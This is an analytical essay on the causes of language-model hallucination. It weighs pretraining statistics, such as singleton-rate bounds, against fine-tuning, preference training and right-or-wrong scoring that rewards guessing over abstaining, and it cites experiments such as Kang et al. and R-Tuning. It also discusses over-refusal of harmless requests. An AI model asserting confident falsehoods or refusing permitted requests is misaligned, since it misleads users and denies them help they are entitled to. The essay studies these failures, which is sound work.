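# Does training for helpfulness and refusal explain why language models hallucinate?

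## What hallucination is and what would count as explaining it

A language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, and the assistants companies build on these models sometimes state falsehoods as if they were facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) opens with an example. On 11 November 2025, the researchers asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said the letters could mean several things and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" listed on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the assistants said it did not recognise the abbreviation.

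Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Some prefer "confabulation". Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* objects to "hallucination" because it makes models sound deranged, when they are doing much the same thing as a student who guesses at random on an exam. The choice of label matters less than the condition that the model presents the statement as fact. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) count only confident errors as hallucinations. They treat a wrong answer that comes with an honest "I might be mistaken" as a hypothesis the user can check.

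Specialists also distinguish falsehoods that contradict the prompt from falsehoods that contradict the world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contained everything needed to answer it correctly. In the PGGB case, the answer was not in the prompt and the model did not have it, so "I don't know" would have been a good reply. The dispute is over how much of this second kind of falsehood comes from training models to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, and how much would occur anyway.

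### Two reasons to decline

Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know, as when an assistant replies "I don't know" to a question about PGGB or asks for more context. A safety refusal means declining a request because it counts as harmful under the developer's rules or the model's training, whether or not the model knows the answer. An assistant that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, may well have the chemistry stored in its weights. Over-refusal is a safety refusal of a harmless request that the model could have met.

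The literature uses "refusal" for all of these. Yona and colleagues chart the "refusal rate" of models on trivia questions, by which they mean abstention. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims progress on "unnecessary refusals to harmless requests", which is over-refusal. So a report that a model "refuses less" could mean that it guesses more or that it turns away fewer harmless requests.

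### What each stage of training rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "I went out with my friend Mr." The preceding text doesn't determine the surname, so the model does best by favouring common ones such as Smith. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Pretraining therefore rewards likely text, and it rewards "I don't know" only where the original writer wrote something similar. This produces a base model, which continues documents but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

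Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token, using the same calculation as before. This rewards the model for matching the example. The person who wrote the example knew the fact or looked it up, but the procedure doesn't check whether the model has learned it too. This is also a problem for examples that express uncertainty. Yona and colleagues note that a fixed example of "I don't know" teaches false uncertainty if the model has learned the fact.

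Preference training uses comparisons instead of single examples: people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some later methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Both approaches favor answers that people prefer, so truth counts only to the extent that the people comparing the answers notice it.

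For questions with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a programming exercise, developers don't need people to judge the model's output. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, a program compares the output with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Abstaining and answering wrongly both get 0, so a guess can never score worse than admitting ignorance.

None of these stages is called "helpfulness training". Developers teach helpfulness mainly through the example answers they choose and the instructions they give to the people who compare answers. They teach safety refusals the same way. Helpfulness and refusal training is therefore one part of post-training, largely separate from reinforcement learning on answers graded right or wrong. A finding that post-training increases hallucination would not show which part caused the increase.

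### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied probability of being right matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain.

A calibrated model might still be unable to identify when to abstain. Yona and colleagues describe a model that attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to hold back because it lacks discrimination, the ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions, with discrimination in line with published measurements. Reducing errors to 5% by abstaining required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

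A developer who sees that tradeoff may decide to let the model answer and accept the errors. That decision would explain why the model keeps stating falsehoods, without assuming that anything in its training pushed it to please people.

### A hundred questions, two models

Suppose two models take a test of 100 factual questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35.

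| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 60% | 55% |
| Error rate (wrong answers out of all questions) | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong answers out of questions attempted | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 22% |

Model A is more accurate, but model B is better on every other measure. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and for a medical question most people would readily choose B.

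The last three rows all measure how much a model hallucinates, and people publish all of them under the same name. OpenAI reports results for two real models that closely resemble A and B. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. OpenAI treats the error rate as the hallucination rate, which is 26% for the newer model. Dividing the same errors by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly gives 33%, and dividing them by the number it attempted gives 54%.

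*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) calculates a hallucination rate from only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The benchmark has 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions, a definition chosen to keep the rate separate from how much a model knows. In the first results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku knew fewer of the answers, with 16% accuracy, but it abstained more often when it didn't know, and its hallucination rate was 26%.

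This rate is often misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item about the same benchmark, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%. Under that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to an impossible 142%. The correct denominator is the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on roughly 40 questions in every 100. Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind the benchmark, later reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. This means that when Astra fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about half the time, not that half of its answers are false. By October 2026, the lowest rate on the company's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience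 v1.1*, was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The highest accuracy, 68%, belonged to a different model, Claude Fable 5.1.

### Three questions and a test

The question of why models hallucinate combines three others: why the model lacks the fact, why it gives a false answer, and why it doesn't abstain.

A model can lack a fact because the training text rarely or never stated it, or because the model did not retain it. More text, larger models and access to a search engine all help. Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on simple factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and have improved much less at distinguishing known facts from unknown ones.

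A model that lacks a fact can still avoid asserting a specific falsehood. Kalai and colleagues (2025) contrast two answers to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer may be true when the precise one is false. An explanation has to account for why the model gives the precise answer. An obvious candidate is that sentences about birthdays in the training text nearly always contain a day and a month.

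Models can also fail to abstain when they do not know the answer. The same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in the autumn. Because the instruction made abstaining the helpful response, a simple tendency to please the user does not explain these answers very well. The three different dates also suggest that the model's probability was spread over many dates, which is a signal a model could use to abstain, though DeepSeek-V3 did not.

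Helpfulness training could explain why a model guesses Kalai's birthday instead of abstaining, without explaining why it doesn't know the date. Much of the disagreement about hallucination is between people answering different questions from this list, and they can all be right.

To say that some part of training explains a falsehood is to claim that the falsehood would disappear if a developer changed that part and kept the rest. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant is not enough to show this, because fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning have all come in between. Comparing two companies' assistants gives even weaker evidence, since almost everything differs between them.

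More than one cause can pass this test. The false expansions of PGGB would probably have disappeared if the pretraining text had spelled it out a thousand times, and they would also have disappeared if post-training had taught the assistants to abstain on unfamiliar abbreviations. So the shares attributed to different causes need not add up to 100%, and a large share for pretraining does not reduce the share for helpfulness training.

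The kind of change the developer makes also matters. If falsehoods vanish when a developer removes preference training, then preference training was producing them, but if they vanish when a developer adds a new reward for abstaining, this shows only that the old training had failed to prevent them. The model must also still give right answers after the change, since a model that abstains on everything never hallucinates. Jackson and colleagues calculate that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested on their main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

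There are five candidate explanations for hallucination. The first is that it originates in pretraining, because a model that fits the statistics of text well will make errors on facts that the text states only once or never. Kalai and colleagues derive a mathematical lower bound on the number of these errors. The second is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers containing facts it never acquired, so it learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts. The third, the people-pleasing explanation, is closest to what people commonly suspect. It holds that preference training teaches models to give confident answers because people like them. The fourth, the scoring explanation, is that right-or-wrong rewards and the benchmarks that resemble them make guessing the best strategy, regardless of what people like. According to the fifth, models acquire the ability to say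 "I don't know" in post-training, since base models rarely express doubt unprompted, and hallucinations occur in the cases that this training has failed to reach.

Training a model to refuse unsafe requests could make hallucination either less or more likely. It might make the model more willing to decline in general, including when it cannot answer a question. Or it might teach the model to decline only when a request is dangerous, in which case it would always answer a harmless question about an obscure abbreviation, even if it couldn't answer correctly.

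## The case that hallucination starts in pretraining

A model can be very good at predicting text and still be a poor source of facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write sentences like this. But if a model uses the same probabilities to write such a sentence from scratch, the sentence will almost certainly be false, because very few of the possible combinations of person, meal, restaurant and day ever happened.

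Kalai and Vempala proved that this conflict persists even when every statement in the training text is true and the facts never change. If they are right, a model hallucinates before anyone has trained it to be helpful or to refuse. Their proof covered only models that write without a prompt and left out abstention. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and abstentions in a 2025 preprint and then in their 2026 article in *Nature*.

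### Using a text generator to judge statements

The extended argument compares two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that generating is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as judging. Whatever makes statements hard to judge therefore makes them hard to generate, and researchers have studied errors of judgement, called classification errors, for decades.

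The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. The training text is assumed to contain no errors. Half the items in a quiz are valid texts, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every text a probability. The model counts as judging a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as judging it an error otherwise.

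Write err_iiv for the share of quiz items the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err for the probability that a text the model generates is an error. The theorem is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration.

The factor of two comes from the case where the model fails the quiz by accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model accepts an error only if it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. So each error it accepts adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

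It can also reject a valid text. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the quiz. About 30% of a calibrated model's output also consists of texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Their share of the output is again about twice the 15% of the quiz the model got wrong, minus the two correction terms.

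The bound is tight in a simple example. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from a model's training data, the only valid answer is the true date, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. It therefore misclassifies only the valid answer, which gives an err_iiv of one half. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

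The argument applies to anything that assigns probabilities to texts, however it works inside and whether or not it produces text one word at a time.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

T is the set of texts above the threshold, and δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of the training text that does. An auditor could estimate δ by sampling from both and counting the texts that fall in T.

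If δ could be large, the theorem would be uninformative, because a big enough δ cancels everything else on the right-hand side. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Pretraining minimises a loss that grows when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. Suppose 60% of the model's output falls in T but only 50% of the training text does. Then the model could predict the training text better by slightly scaling down all its probabilities in T and scaling up the rest. If s is the factor that multiplies the probabilities in T, then s = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and the slope of the loss at that point, ignoring its sign, equals δ. So whenever δ isn't zero, a small rescaling would reduce the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

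This is a reason to expect a small δ in a well-trained model that is flexible enough to make the adjustment, but it doesn't guarantee one in any particular model. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 support this expectation, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after post-training.

A small δ is also a weak requirement, because δ measures only one crude kind of mismatch between the model and its training text. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero despite encoding nothing about language. The argument therefore applies even if the model is not a near-perfect copy of its training text.

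### Facts that appear once

Getting a number from the theorem requires knowing how badly a model would do on the quiz. It might do very well on facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen someone's birthday cannot tell the true date from the other 364.

Kalai and Vempala estimate how often a model will meet a birthday it hasn't seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species, the next one has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates how often the model will meet a fact of that kind that was missing from its training text. Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. Kalai and colleagues use a version that ignores abstentions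 and call it the singleton rate, sr.

The resulting bound holds with at least 99% probability for any training method:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The numerator above it is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". The term with N, the number of training examples, allows for random variation in which facts the training text contained.

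Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then sr, the share of statements that appear only once, is 0.20. The correction for wrong answers is 2/364, or 0.005, and the correction for sampling is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.015. The bound is therefore about 0.18 − δ. For a calibrated base model δ is close to zero, so the model would give a false birthday at least about 18% of the time.

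| Training examples (N) | Sampling correction | Lower bound on errors if δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The lower bound falls to about 0.08 − δ with a million examples because the proof guarantees less when the sample is small, not because a model with less data hallucinates less. Kalai and colleagues' supplement gives a matching upper bound: a calibrated model can keep its error rate to at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where sr is the singleton rate, max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers, and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements, that is 0.201. The best calibrated model therefore errs roughly 18% to 20% of the time, so the singleton rate is close to that model's actual error rate.

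Training can't depend on a birthday that the training text leaves out, so the proof can treat that birthday as if it were picked at random after training. Whatever probabilities the model then gives the possible dates, each date is equally likely to be the right one. On average, the model therefore does no better than a coin flip on the part of the quiz about people whose birthdays were left out.

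The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements were all about one million celebrities, then 20 million of the 21 million people in the text, or 95%, would appear only once, and sr would still be 0.20. The error rate applies when users ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would see many more errors.

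More data will not necessarily lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a constant share of the items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which leaves some repeated facts appearing only once.

### An experiment with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a random number of times, sampled 10,000 records for training, and had the model generate 10,000 new ones. As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of generated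 records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

That is half the slope one might expect from the monofact rate alone. But miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose with the monofact rate, so the two results are compatible. Miao and Kearns found that the precise coefficients varied a lot with the type of model and the data. They treat the theory as a guide to the direction of the effects and did not try to confirm the exact inequality.

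They then fine-tuned four small neural language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and data with fewer one-off facts again produced less hallucination. The experiment tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but both used the same next-token objective, which is what the theory is about.

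Miao and Kearns got their more surprising result by deliberately making calibration worse. Near the end of training T5-Small on data with a monofact rate of about 28%, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by roughly 40%, which is consistent with the theory. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

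The 40% figure has two limitations. The same late repetition increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current assistants, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also measured hallucination in text that the model wrote freely, where it can produce fewer false biographies by writing more often about the people it has learned most about. That doesn't help when a user asks about a particular person, and accuracy on such questions did not improve.

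The experiment changed only how often facts repeated, keeping the size of the training set fixed, and this changed how much the models hallucinated. It involved no preference or refusal training. But the models were very small by current standards, and the facts were artificially uniform. The journal also lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which are the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so the check was not fully independent.

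### Invented references and other poor fits

The singleton argument does not easily explain why models invent academic references, an error as notorious as the made-up court cases that lawyers have been fined for submitting. A published paper rarely appears only once in a large body of text. Even if nobody cites it, its title appears on its authors' web pages, in their CVs and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason why a model must invent references.

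The OpenAI preprint "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports how three assistants answered in May 2025 when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed in 2001. All three gave false titles. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

Kalai and colleagues attribute errors like these to poor model fit, meaning that the information was in the training text, perhaps many times, but the model did not store it reliably. A database filled from the same text would have made fewer of these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible reason, since a model's parameters have to encode much besides titles.

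The quiz theorem also covers poor fit. If no setting of a model's parameters would let it do well on the quiz, then err_iiv is large and the model must make errors. A clear example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

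In a modern case, DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out first and counts correctly. The preprint also lists other sources of error unrelated to one-off facts: problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, trick questions unlike anything in the training text, and falsehoods in the training text itself.

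A fair objection is that "poor fit" is mostly diagnosed after the error, whereas the singleton rate could be counted in advance and gives a definite prediction. The bound is only a minimum, so extra errors don't contradict it, but the best-known kind of hallucination lies outside the part of the theory that makes predictions. The more general claim that these errors can arise in pretraining still holds, because a model that stored a title badly did so before anyone trained it to please users.

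### How a model can escape the bound

The bound applies to models with a small δ, and a developer can choose to build one with a larger δ. Suppose two models have memorised the same birthdays from the same training text. When asked about anyone else, the first abstains as often as the training text does for that question and otherwise picks a date at random, while the second always answers "I don't know".

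The guessing model, from Kalai and colleagues' supplement, has a δ of zero and, with a singleton rate of 0.20, gives a false birthday about 20% of the time. The abstaining model never gives a false birthday, but its δ is about 0.20 because it outputs "I don't know" where the training text would have supplied a date. That δ is large enough to make the bound negative.

Pretraining favours a model that guesses over one that abstains. When a new obituary gives a birthday, the model that guesses has assigned the true date a small probability and the model that abstains has assigned it none, so the guessing model predicts the text better. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model learns how often writers abstain, and writers abstain when they themselves don't know, which has little to do with what the model has memorised.

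The abstaining model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it doesn't match the distribution of its training text. Its stated confidence still matches its accuracy. Users of an assistant don't need it to match the training text, so losing that match does not in itself harm them.

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucination, though. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) argue that hallucination is unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's original setting if a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, a property they call innovation. If at most K statements are true, and each of the |U| unseen statements is equally likely to be among them, then any particular unseen statement is true with a probability of at most K/|U|. That probability is tiny because possible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths. An unseen statement that the model generates is therefore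 almost certainly false, whether the model spreads its probability over many such statements or concentrates it on one.

So a badly calibrated model will still get birthdays wrong if it makes them up. To avoid these errors, it has to stop asserting arbitrary facts it hasn't seen, as the abstaining model does. The result depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true, which is plainly wrong for sums or grammar, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new cases. Das and Srivastava tested a case that breaks their assumptions, using simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and found that innovation and hallucination still rose together. But they counted text as "hallucination" if a judge didn't think it could be a review, which is very different from a false statement of fact.

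### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers go further and conclude that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The best-known proof is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer and define hallucination as any failure to give that answer.

The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's technique for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models in a given class, at every stage of their training, and all the questions. It then constructs the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on down the list. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a variation makes each of them wrong about infinitely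 many. Better training or a larger model doesn't help, because the improved model was already on the list.

In reply, the preprint gives a counterexample under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". A system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else.

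Both results are correct because they define hallucination differently. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is a failure whenever the question has an answer, so the calculator and database fail constantly. Their result shows that no model can answer every question correctly, and Kalai and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to try to answer every question. That reply is right if hallucination means a plausible falsehood presented as fact. Xu and colleagues nearly concede this, since they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates and that their theorem doesn't apply to systems that consult outside sources.

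They disagree, for example, about hard computations. Xu and colleagues count these among the problems on which models are bound to hallucinate. The preprint, by contrast, accepts "I don't know" as a valid answer to a request to decrypt a coded message, which no efficient program can do.

The theorem also explains little about real errors. Its proof constructs a truth that contradicts the models, but doesn't indicate that the actual world is like that. The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. The infinitely many questions a model gets wrong can still be a vanishingly small share of the ones people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a later paper, makes this point in its title. The singleton bound is more modest but more useful, because it identifies and quantifies the facts at risk.

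Errors are inevitable for base models that predict well and have not seen every fact. "Inevitable only for base models" is a little too strong, since a base model that recited random passages from an error-free training text would make no errors. Such a model would be terrible at predicting new text, though, so nobody would call its pretraining a success.

### What the argument leaves open

The pretraining account explains well why a model lacks a fact: the fact was absent from the training data or rare in it, or the model stored it badly. It also explains why the model produces a precise falsehood instead, since a good predictor produces sentences like the ones it was trained on.

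The explanation Kalai and colleagues give for why models don't abstain covers only base models. But the DeepSeek-V3 that made up birthdays for Adam Kalai had already been through post-training, which could in principle have taught it to abstain instead of guessing. They accept that they need a separate explanation for why this didn't happen, and they argue that benchmarks reward guessing.

The bound also doesn't establish how many of an assistant's falsehoods are left over from pretraining. It sets a minimum error rate for a calibrated base model, and that minimum may disappear once post-training raises δ. If an assistant still makes the same errors, post-training may have done too little to remove them, or some part of it may have taught the assistant to guess.

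## The case that fine-tuning teaches models to answer beyond what they know

In April 2023 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, gave a lecture at UC Berkeley on why language models make things up. Berkeley News released it as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. He attributed the problem partly to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers written by people. Those people know things the model doesn't, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the facts.

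On this account, post-training teaches models to answer beyond what they know, as well as leaving the base model's guesses in place. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already pointed to the same gap between what a model knows and what the people it imitates know.

### One question, two models

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Schulman's argument with an example. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo". If a base model's pretraining data mentioned the film many times, the model can fit the example by retrieving the stored title, so it learns to answer from stored information. A model whose pretraining data never mentioned the film has no title to retrieve, but training still adjusts its weights until it produces one.

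If a cautious writer supplies "I don't know" instead, that is the right lesson for the second model, but it teaches the first to withhold a fact it has. Schulman also warned of this reverse failure.

| | Example answer: "Solo" | Example answer: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Learns to report what it knows | Learns to withhold what it knows |
| Model lacks the fact | Learns to answer without knowing | Learns to abstain |

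The writer can't tell which row applies, and the row may change with the next base model. Replacing the writer with a stronger AI system doesn't help. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the 2023 Alpaca recipe, would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more often.

### Why one film title would affect other answers

Learning to say "Solo" without any basis is harmless in itself, since the answer is true. The argument needs the habit to spread to other questions. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a mechanism. A model that can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer can still reduce its training loss by learning what sort of answer usually follows unfamiliar questions. They call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

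P_unf = argmin over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer to example i, and L is the training loss. P is a single distribution over answers that ignores the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P simply matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If those answers are all film titles and birthdays, the blind guess is a film title or a birthday. If they are all "I don't know", it is "I don't know".

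Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to the familiar ones were split evenly among A to D. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards an even split between B and C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were also split evenly among all four letters, the probabilities moved towards an even split among all four.

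In their second experiment, they sampled 12 answers to each trivia question from the base model and counted the wrong ones to measure unfamiliarity. Then they fine-tuned three models on the same questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it answered wrongly more often as test questions became less familiar. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it abstained more as questions became less familiar. For the third, they used just as many "I don't know" answers but assigned them to questions at random, and it abstained at about the same rate whether or not a question was familiar.

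This directly supports Schulman, because only the target answers differed between the three models. It also shows that the model had some internal signal of familiarity and that fine-tuning determined how the model used it. But Kang and colleagues trained a single small model on one narrow task at a time, and they concede that their account explains little about questions on which a model has partial knowledge.

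### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of new facts in the data used to fine-tune PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. The data consisted of questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model already knew, they sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and counted a question as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size in which the share of unknown questions ranged from 0% to 100%.

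The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at peak accuracy on held-back questions, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned few of the unknown examples, and deleting them from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they reduced accuracy substantially. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on questions that the base model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after 50 passes.

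A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known ones should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well should lower its score by 4.15 points. The actual scores were somewhat higher, but the drop was almost the same, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

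Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to generate ungrounded answers. But their main experiment gave the model no way to abstain. Much of the damage was also to facts the model had known, whereas Schulman was talking about questions it could never answer.

Gekhman later co-wrote *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which argues instead that new facts overwrite old ones stored in a similar way. The researchers trained models on invented facts about places. After a model learned that a made-up city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the harm came from imitating ungrounded answers, the codes should have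 been as harmful as the names, because the model had no basis for answering questions about either.

They also found that self-distillation can teach a model new facts with little forgetting. This method penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier snapshot of itself. Self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

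This is good evidence that interference causes most of the damage Gekhman and colleagues measured. It doesn't refute Schulman, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. An invented expansion of PGGB wouldn't count. The relevant evidence for questions like that one is the trivia experiment with the randomly placed "I don't know" answers.

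### Marking what the model doesn't know

If the writer can't tell what the model knows, the developer can test the model. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the base model every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. The main version of their method kept the correct answer as the training target and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A variant replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty. They then fine-tuned three early open models for one pass over the data.

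On questions with false premises, LLaMA-13B declined 95.9% of the time after R-Tuning and only 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The test contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The comparison with the base model matters more for Schulman's argument. The base model declined 24.1% of the time when told that it could, so ordinary fine-tuning made it less likely to decline. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered the rate for the 3-billion-parameter model, but it raised the rate for LLaMA-7B from 8.9% to 18.4%, so imitating answers doesn't always suppress abstention.

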